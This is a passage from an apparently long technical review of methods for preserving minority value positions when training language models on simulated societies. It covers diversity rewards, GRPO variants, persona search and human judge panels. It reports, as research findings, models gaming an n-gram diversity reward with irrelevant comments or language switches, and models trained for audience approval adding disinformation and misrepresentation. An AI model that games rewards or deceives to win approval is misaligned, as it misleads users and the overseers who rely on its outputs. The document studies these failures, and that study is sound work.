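4. The rarest answer in the top pool becomes the preferred one, and the most common answer in the bottom pool becomes the rejected one. Rarity can mean a low probability under the model, unusual words or the verdict of another model.
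5. The model trains on this pair with the usual DPO loss.

In one test, Lanchantin and colleagues had each model generate 10,000 random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Developers populate simulated societies in a similar way. For each attribute, the researchers divided the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of correctly formatted outputs.

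| Model | First names | Cities | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Llama after ordinary DPO | 12% | 3% | 11% |
| Llama after DivPO | 52% | 45% | 65% |

(The trained models in the table wrote fresh answers throughout training, and this version of DivPO measured rarity by word frequency.)

This greatly increases variety, but people with 6,500 different occupations could still all agree about frail parents. The score also isn't compared with one from real people. Any real group of 10,000 people includes many nurses and drivers, so 65% may already be too high.

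In that test, every correctly formatted person counted as equally good. Quality did affect the choice in a second test, where the model listed five words for a story. As ρ rose from 10% to 50%, the average number of different words in 16 answers rose from 34 to 72. Over the same range, the share of comparisons in which the reward model rated the trained model's answer above the untrained model's fell from 84% to 40%.

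DivPO's quality threshold could work against minority answers on contested questions. Suppose the quality score is the invented society's ratings, with every A answer scoring 5.8 and every B answer 4.2. The B answers then fill the bottom pool, and the model learns to prefer an unusual A answer to a typical B answer. B answers can enter the top pool only if writing quality varies enough to outweigh popularity. If good writing adds up to two points and bad writing subtracts up to two, scores run from 2.2 to 7.8. With ρ at 30%, the cut-off is 6.12, and the best B answer just gets in at 6.2.

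A separately trained reward model may have the same bias. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) describes how to check for this by having the reward model score possible answers to survey questions, turning the scores into a distribution of opinion, and comparing it with the opinions of different human groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward with a set of reward functions whose differing scores reflect disagreements among people. If DivPO used each function separately, B answers could pass the threshold for the functions that score them highly.

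### Multiplying quality by difference

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Darling, a method that rewards every answer in a group instead of picking one pair. Darling draws eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier compares every two answers to decide whether they mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity. Darling then applies a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, as in Anantaprayoon and colleagues' negotiation training.

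Suppose seven of the eight answers express A and one expresses B, and the classifier sorts them correctly.

| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each A answer | 5.8 | 1/7 | 0.83 | −0.42 |
| The B answer | 4.2 | 7/7 | 4.20 | +2.95 |

Darling therefore strongly promotes the same B answer that DivPO would put in the bottom pool. Like the additive bonus, it pushes towards evenness.

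Li and colleagues tested Darling on ordinary user requests. They measured diversity with NoveltyBench, which counts how many meaningfully different answers a model gives to the same prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 5.28 before training, 2.08 after training for quality alone, 4.34 after DivPO and 5.49 after Darling. Darling also did best on quality, with a win rate of 55.2% on a standard test of helpfulness, compared with 48.7% after training for quality alone. Adding the diversity and quality scores instead of multiplying them gave similar diversity (5.23).

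### When the group average cancels the bonus

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO can undo a diversity reward by subtracting the group's average reward. An answer that differs from the others in its group also makes them differ from it, which raises their rewards and therefore the average that GRPO subtracts.

In a group of two, subtracting the average cancels the diversity bonus completely. Suppose both answers have a quality of 5 and each earns a bonus of 3 if they differ. Two different answers score 8 each, and two identical answers score 5 each. In both cases the average equals each answer's score, so subtracting it leaves zero, and training treats two different answers the same as two identical ones.

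In a group of K answers, a bonus based on comparing answers in pairs has only (K − 2) / (2(K − 1)) of the weight it would have if training counted each answer's full effect on the group. This fraction is one third for groups of four, three sevenths for groups of eight, and always less than one half. In the invented society, a developer who trained with GRPO instead of selecting from pairs would need a bonus above 3 with groups of four and above 2.33 with groups of eight. With groups of two, the fraction is zero, so no bonus would be large enough.

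Gao and colleagues' alternative to GRPO, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward. They compared the two methods on NoveltyBench with a reward that multiplies quality by diversity. GRPO's answers lost their diversity in every run, while Team-GRPO's stayed diverse.

This seems to conflict with Darling's good results, though group size may partly explain the difference. In Gao and colleagues' calculations, GRPO with the best-tuned diversity bonus achieved on average 96% of the possible objective with groups of eight, the size Li and colleagues used, but only 11% with groups of two. The two teams also trained different models, and only Li and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from its starting point.

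### Searching for personas that cover the range

Developers can also optimize for diversity at step 1, without training any model. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) searched for a program that writes varied personas on any topic. They used 50 questionnaires, most with two or three axes on which people can differ. The program places each of 25 people on these axes and writes a full description of each. A language model plays the personas and answers the questionnaire. Six scores measure how well the answers fill the space of possible answers, such as how much of it they cover and how large the biggest gap is. Another model rewrites the program, and the search keeps the versions with the best scores.

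The best program scored 0.82 for coverage on ten questionnaires that the search had not used. Personas from a dataset based on US demographics scored 0.73, and a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to maximize diversity scored 0.65. The best program also worked well when two other models played the personas.

Some of the six scores increase when personas move to the extremes, so the search could have produced unrealistic ones. To check, Paglieri and colleagues had three judge models rate 1,000 personas, and the judges rated between 93.0% and 99.2% of them as realistic. On a personality questionnaire, 98% of the personas fell within the range of 1,000 real people. The personas covered 62.9% of the human distribution, compared with 51.5% for the demographic dataset, and matched human frequencies more closely (KL divergence of 0.99 against 3.00).

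Paglieri and colleagues conclude that covering the range doesn't conflict with matching human proportions. That is plausible for personality traits, on which people vary widely while simulated people cluster around agreeable answers, but it may not hold for questions on which most people agree. If 25 personas were spread evenly between the answers to the frail parent question, about 12 would hold B. Paglieri and colleagues suggest covering the range first and then resampling the personas to match any desired proportions. With B at 10%, resampling would leave two or three of the 25 holding B.

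The personas answered each question alone, and the researchers erased their memories after every question. The results therefore measure the views personas have when they are created, but not whether they keep them. The results also depend on the questionnaire covering the right topics, because views outside the chosen axes don't add to the scores.

### Rewards for perspectives and for human proportions

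At least one reward uses value perspectives directly. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to present several defensible perspectives in one answer. Each training question came with at least five reference perspectives, drawn mostly from a dataset that a model wrote and people reviewed. The reward has three parts: coverage (the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches), uniqueness (the share of the answer's perspectives that don't repeat others) and a small amount for correct formatting.

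Suppose the reference perspectives on the frail parent are duty, the children's independence, the parent's wishes, fairness among siblings and cost. An answer lists four perspectives, but two are versions of duty, and the others are independence and cost. Its coverage is 3/5 because it includes three of the five references, and its uniqueness is 3/4 because three of its four perspectives are distinct.

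Training raised the average coverage score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 16.6 to 46.7. Explicitly asking the untrained model for several perspectives gave only 27.2. The reward counts a rare perspective on the reference list as much as a common one, but gives no credit for coverage to a perspective missing from the list. The trained model produces a list of perspectives, whereas an agent in a simulated society has to speak for one position, so a developer could turn each listed perspective into a separate persona or training example.

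Training can use the share of survey respondents who gave each answer as a target. In Gao and colleagues' version, an answer's reward is twice its target share, minus the share of the other answers in its group that match it. They tested their method, Team-GRPO, on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. With groups of two, standard GRPO made the model converge on the majority answer and raised the squared distance from human opinion from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

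Applied to a question with two positions, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that GRPO with groups of eight eliminates any position with a target below about 29%. Larger groups would not protect small minorities, because the cut-off stays at 25% or above even when groups are very large. A developer could therefore set B's target at 10% in the reward and still have GRPO eliminate B.

Other researchers also train models towards stated proportions. GDPO, a method covered in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, trains towards each country's distribution of opinion. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to draw answers in whatever proportions the prompt describes. According to the paper, the basic difficulty is that GRPO needs a reward for each answer, but a proportion is a property of many answers together.

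### Earning the bonus without a minority position

A model can earn a diversity reward by varying its wording. Li and colleagues replaced Darling's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the model learned to switch to another language or to add irrelevant comments after the solution, such as how hard the problem was and how it would rate itself. On ordinary requests, the word-sequence reward produced 3.59 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.49 for the classifier.

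A classifier of meaning fixes this only partly, because it may count two answers with the same position as different if their reasons differ. When Li and colleagues asked a Darling-trained model for one place to buy a wallet, two of its four answers named the same brand, but the researchers called these two "meaningfully distinct" because the reasons differed. If the classifier counted all eight answers about the frail parent as distinct because of their reasons, every diversity score would be 1, the rewards would return to 5.8 and 4.2, and training would favour A. To protect B, the developer would need to identify the position in each answer first and reward diversity only between positions.

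Invented positions are a harder problem. Suppose one agent in the simulated society claims that the state should assign frail parents to strangers by lottery, which nobody in the human population believes. Of the other agents, 89 hold A and 10 hold B. With b = 3, a position's score is 7 minus its share of the agents, so A scores 6.11, B scores 6.90 and the lottery scores 6.99. Whenever the bonus is large enough to save B, the rarest position scores highest, even if an agent made it up.

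A quality threshold based on the agents' ratings can't separate B from the lottery, since their average ratings are 4.20 and 4.02. Human target shares can separate them because the lottery's target is zero. Reference perspectives are less strict, since an invented perspective earns nothing for coverage in Fu and colleagues' reward but can still improve uniqueness. Adding the lottery to the answer in the earlier example would raise its uniqueness from 3/4 to 4/5. People outside the loop could check whether anyone holds the rewarded positions.

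The classifier may also fail to tell minority positions apart. Darling's classifier agreed with human annotators on 78% of 100 held-out pairs, but those annotators compared answers to open-ended requests, mostly creative ones. Suppose 8 of the 10 B agents think children owe money but not a home, and the other 2 think they owe nothing. If the classifier merges the two groups, both get the same bonus, and the smaller group loses every time the two meet because its rating is lower (4.04 against 4.16).

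Fu and colleagues found that their similarity model treated different perspectives as the same when they shared words from the question or began with the same phrases. To address this, they masked the question's frequent words and allowed each listed perspective to match only one reference. For a simulated society, developers could also test the classifier beforehand on pairs of answers written by people who hold different minority positions.

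### Training steps and generations

| Experiment | Length |
|---|---|
| DivPO, personas | 50 to 350 training steps |
| DivPO, story words | 1,000 training steps |
| Darling, smaller model | 10 passes over 10,000 prompts (about 3,100 steps) |
| Team-GRPO and GRPO, survey opinions | 200 training steps |
| *Persona Generators* | 500 rounds of search, no training |

None of these experiments retrained a simulated society and then used it to produce the next training set. Darling, Team-GRPO and the version of DivPO in the table of personas draw new answers from the current model during training, so they show that a diversity reward can keep working while the model changes. But the source of the quality scores stayed the same. In a society whose retrained agents do the rating, the scores would change too.

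This can turn a small error in the bonus into a total loss. Suppose the developers of the invented society use Team-GRPO and keep the original 100 agents as raters. By Gao and colleagues' formula, B's share ends up at 0.5 − 0.4/b, where b is the bonus, so a bonus of 1 gives exactly 10%. The bonus can be smaller here because Team-GRPO counts each answer's full effect. If the developers set the bonus slightly wrong, at 0.9 or 1.1, B stays at 5.6% or 13.6%.

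If the retrained agents do the rating instead, the error compounds with each generation. With a bonus of 0.9, B's share falls to 5.6%, then 0.6%, then zero. With a bonus of 1.1, it rises to 13.6%, 16.9% and 20.0%, and keeps rising towards half. To prevent this, the developers would have to keep the raters fixed or reset the bonus after every generation using a human estimate of B's share.

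## Human judges kept outside the loop

Developers who reset a diversity bonus after each generation need an estimate of the minority's share that doesn't come from the society itself. Held-out human judges can provide one by rating the trained model's answers, and their ratings never enter training. This check comes after step 5 of the procedure, so it can detect a loss of minority positions but prevents one only if developers act on the result. The experiments with such judges mostly cover one or two rounds of training, and none tracked a minority value position.

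### Why the ratings must stay out of training

A rating reflects both the quality of an answer and the judge's error, such as a bias toward a confident tone. Developers who keep the best-rated answers therefore keep some that owe their rating to error. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, error accounts for half of a selected answer's lead over the average rating, on average. When the error is a consistent bias, a model trained on the selected answers learns to write in the way that triggers it. This also happens with human raters, and asking the same people again won't reveal the problem, because they still prefer the confident tone.

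Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's ratings differ from people's in *SOTOPIA-π*. In their simulations, two agents play characters with private goals, such as persuading a friend to join a weekend trip, and GPT-4 rates each character's success from 0 to 10. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on highly rated conversations between GPT-4 agents, on the top-rated fifth of its own conversations, or on both in that order. GPT-4 and human judges then rated the resulting models on 14 difficult tasks.

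| Agent | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Gap | Correlation of the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Trained on its own conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Trained on both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

GPT-4 rated the best trained model almost as highly as itself, but people rated the model about a point below GPT-4. Training did improve the model, by 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings but only 1.40 points in people's ratings, a little more than half as much. GPT-4 also became worse at telling which of this model's conversations were good, as shown by the lower correlation between its ratings and people's.

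GPT-4 may favour text that resembles its own, since two of the three trained models had imitated it. That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4 overrated the real GPT-4 agents by only 0.64. The human figures are also imprecise, because Wang and colleagues could afford ratings for only 28 conversations per model. With so few, the difference between the best trained model and GPT-4 could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

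A pipeline that selected answers by a model's coherence scores, like those in Sela's experiment, would probably develop a similar gap.

### Judges who approve of the wrong thing

Keeping judges out of training doesn't help if they answer the wrong question. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained models to please a simulated audience and found that deception often increased along with approval. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 personas played by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model for one pass on the messages the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what each persona thought of the messages.

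The table gives results for the second version. El and Zou count a figure that is missing from the source material as disinformation.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Problem | Share of messages before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
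| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem type (two models, five types). The abstract somewhat overstates the trade-off in sales, because it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a different version of the training. In the version with the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The harms also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the personas by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography, approval rose again, and so did misrepresentation and populist language. But disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

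GPT-4o did most of the checking for these problems, and people reviewed 100 of its verdicts. They mostly agreed with it, but it missed four of the ten messages they considered unsafe encouragement.

El and Zou used held-out human judges for one result. They showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated result. But the survey didn't ask whether the pitches were accurate, so a developer who relied on this panel alone would have judged the training a success. One trained model had described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned silicone, and a shopper who saw only the pitch couldn't notice that.

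Asking judges which answer they prefer would be a similar mistake when the aim is to protect minority values. If 90% of the judges think grown children must take in a frail parent, the panel may prefer a model that has lost the opposite view. The human ratings of Stable Alignment and MATRIX couldn't have revealed such a loss, because they covered harmlessness and similar qualities. It would be better to ask people who hold a position whether an answer expresses it as they would, and then count how often the model gives such answers.

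### Positions that no answer expresses

Judges can't choose a position that none of the answers they see contains. If a model expresses position B (children need not take the parent in) in 1% of its answers, a set of four independent answers will include B only about 4% of the time. In the other 96% of cases, a judge who holds B can only pick the least objectionable answer supporting A, and that choice is recorded as a preference for A.

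Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this problem is common. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked one of four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, such as a request for travel recommendations. For most requests, two answers were at opposite ends of one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map (traditional to secular-rational, or survival to self-expression), a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer.

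People's choices centred on the balanced answers, but in every country a substantial share leaned towards each corner of the map. By contrast, the 21 tested models gave English answers that were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive, and that matched only 41% of people's preferences. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because people chose among prepared answers, some deliberately one-sided, while the models wrote their own. The classification of the models' answers adds to the uncertainty, because GPT-4o did it and was 80–91% accurate on the prepared answers.

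Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy is negatively-correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. They implement this by asking one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. Raising the temperature had no consistent effect.

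More varied candidate answers also made the resulting preferences easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose answers on behalf of each of the four values, then fine-tuned models on these choices. The tuned models beat the originals only about half the time when the candidates were independent samples, even from 21 different models, but about 70–90% of the time when the candidates were deliberately different. This shows that the variety of candidates matters, but because GPT-4o both made the choices and scored the results, it doesn't show that people would see the same improvement.

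Deliberately different answers show held-out judges what a model can write when a prompt asks for variety, but users mostly see what it writes by default. A model could express position B on request and never mention it otherwise, so developers should have the judges rate both kinds of sample. Developers could also include a B answer written by a person. If judges who hold B nearly always pick that answer over everything the model wrote, the model probably either no longer expresses their position or caricatures it.

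Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. They made it for training, and anyone whose choices a developer trains on is no longer a held-out judge. A developer who wants to use the dataset for both training and judging should hold out every comparison made by some of the people. A typical annotator contributed 67 comparisons, so if the developer held out only a few of them, the model could learn that person's taste from the others.

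### Pooling the ratings

Combining even a well-chosen panel's ratings into one number can hide a minority's views. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model trained on everyone's ratings learns an average that weights each group by its share of the ratings.

Suppose 90% of judges hold value A and 10% hold value B, and each judge prefers the answer that reflects their own value nine times out of ten. The pooled preference for B is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The reward model therefore ranks A first for everybody, which is wrong for B's holders in nine comparisons out of ten. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting loss for a group. The bound rises as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

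The experiment testing the argument used two groups of users with different preferences. GPT-4 played all the users, so no human ratings are involved. The last column, calculated here from the paper's figures, weights each group by its size.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average, groups weighted equally | Average, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
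| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin flip. A developer who tested it on a representative sample of users would still measure 68.9% accuracy, slightly higher than when the groups were equal and the model served both well.

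Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a separate reward model for each group. Their procedure assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats. It sorted all the users correctly after four repetitions. They then train the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. On one pair of groups, its answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. With a single reward model and a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. The majority lost nothing in this comparison, though the test used only 50 prompts and GPT-4 as the judge.

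Such a good result may be less likely when values are contested. If each group's reward is the share of answers that express its position, the worst-off group's reward is highest when A and B each get half of the answers. Like several of the diversity rewards, the method would then overrepresent a position that 10% of people hold. Reporting the lowest group score without training on it avoids this problem and still reveals a group's loss that the average hides.

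### Who sits on the panel

A random panel may contain nobody from the minority. If 10% of people hold B, a panel of 20 randomly drawn judges includes none of them with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. The chance of including at most one is 39%, and one person's ratings aren't enough to distinguish the group's view from personal taste. A panel needs at least 29 judges to bring the chance of having no B holder below 5%. If 1% of people hold a position, a panel of 20 includes none of them 82% of the time.

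Developers can avoid this risk by reserving seats for each group. With ten judges who hold A and ten who hold B, they can report each group's ratings separately and weight them by population share when they need an overall figure.

Reporting results by group has already changed model rankings in large surveys. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected conversations with 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, sampled across 22 demographic groups. Age divided people most, and a model's rank could change substantially between age groups. Ties also depended on the question. People named an overall winner in 90% of comparisons, but 65% of comparisons on "Trust, Ethics & Safety" ended in a tie. Broad questions about ethics may therefore waste much of a small panel's effort, which is another reason to ask whether an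 answer expresses a specific position.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends reporting the error for the worst-served group and giving uncertainty intervals for small groups, because errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose a country has equal numbers of older and younger people, and 90% of the older people but only 10% of the younger people think children must take in a frail parent. A model that answers yes half the time for both groups would match the national average exactly, even though it is off by 40 percentage points for each group.

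Age and sex are still poor substitutes for value positions. Candidates could state their positions directly in a short survey, but they would have to complete it well before the task, or it might influence how they read the answers.

A panel can also be too uniform in background. Wang and colleagues recruited only residents of the United States and the United Kingdom, and they initially looked for judges whose scores were close to those of four in-house raters. When two judges disagreed strongly, for example by more than five points on the goal scale, the researchers discarded the ratings and collected new ones. This affected about 20% of the data. The policy is reasonable when the question is whether a character reached a goal, since a large disagreement may mean that someone misread the conversation. On a question of value, it would remove the disagreement the panel is meant to measure.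 Wang and colleagues also accepted some judges with unusual scores because their written reasons made sense, an approach better suited to questions of value.

Tired judges are another source of error. El and Zou divided 49 comparisons between two groups of 20 people to avoid fatigue, and inserted two questions that told participants which option to select. One person in each group failed this check. The risk is greater for a small minority group, because the same people may have to judge every generation. They would get tired and might also grow used to the model's version of their position.

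Replacing some human judges with models works worst on questions where people disagree. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) used language models to predict how people from different demographic groups would rate texts. The predictions were generally no worse for rare groups than for common ones, but the models struggled with conversation tasks on which people often disagreed. In a small medical study with four human raters, *The Biased Oracle* (2025) found that models' empathy ratings were further from the human average when people disagreed more.

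### From a warning to a stopping rule

Wang and colleagues and El and Zou reported their judges' findings after training had ended, when the findings could no longer affect the model. To protect a position, developers have to decide in advance what a bad result will make them do. A workable rule could look like this:

1. Name the positions to protect and estimate how many people hold each.
2. Set the share below which training will stop, before the first generation.
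3. After every generation, collect fresh answers to questions that were not in the training data, and have people who hold each position count the answers that express it.
4. If a count is too low, return to the last model that passed.
5. Change the selection rule, the human-written data or the diversity bonus before training again, since the same settings would probably produce the same loss.

The rule is more reliable with more answers. Suppose B should make up 10% of the answers, and the developers want to know if its share has halved. With 300 answers, they could stop if 21 or fewer express B. They would then stop by mistake about 5% of the time when B is still at 10%, and miss the problem about 5% of the time when B has fallen to 5%. With only 100 answers and a limit of five, they would stop by mistake about as often but miss the problem 38% of the time.

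If each generation has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over ten generations is 40%. Requiring a second sample to confirm the first would cut that chance to about 2.5%, but the rule would then catch a halving only about 90% of the time.

Such a check is affordable for a few positions. If three people each read all 300 answers and spend a minute on each, the work takes 15 hours in total. Zhang and colleagues paid their annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, so one position would cost between $420 and $1,350 per generation. Thirty positions would cost up to about $40,000. Checking less often saves money but can let a position nearly disappear, as B did within two generations in the invented society.

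A stopping rule also lets a little information from the judges back into development. Suppose the developers keep adjusting their settings and test 20 new models, none of which has preserved B. If the panel wrongly passes 5% of such models, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The developers would then have selected a model because this panel happened to misjudge it, much as a training pipeline selects answers that exploit a judge's errors. A second panel, with new people and new questions, should therefore test the final model once, and the developers should publish the result even if the model fails.
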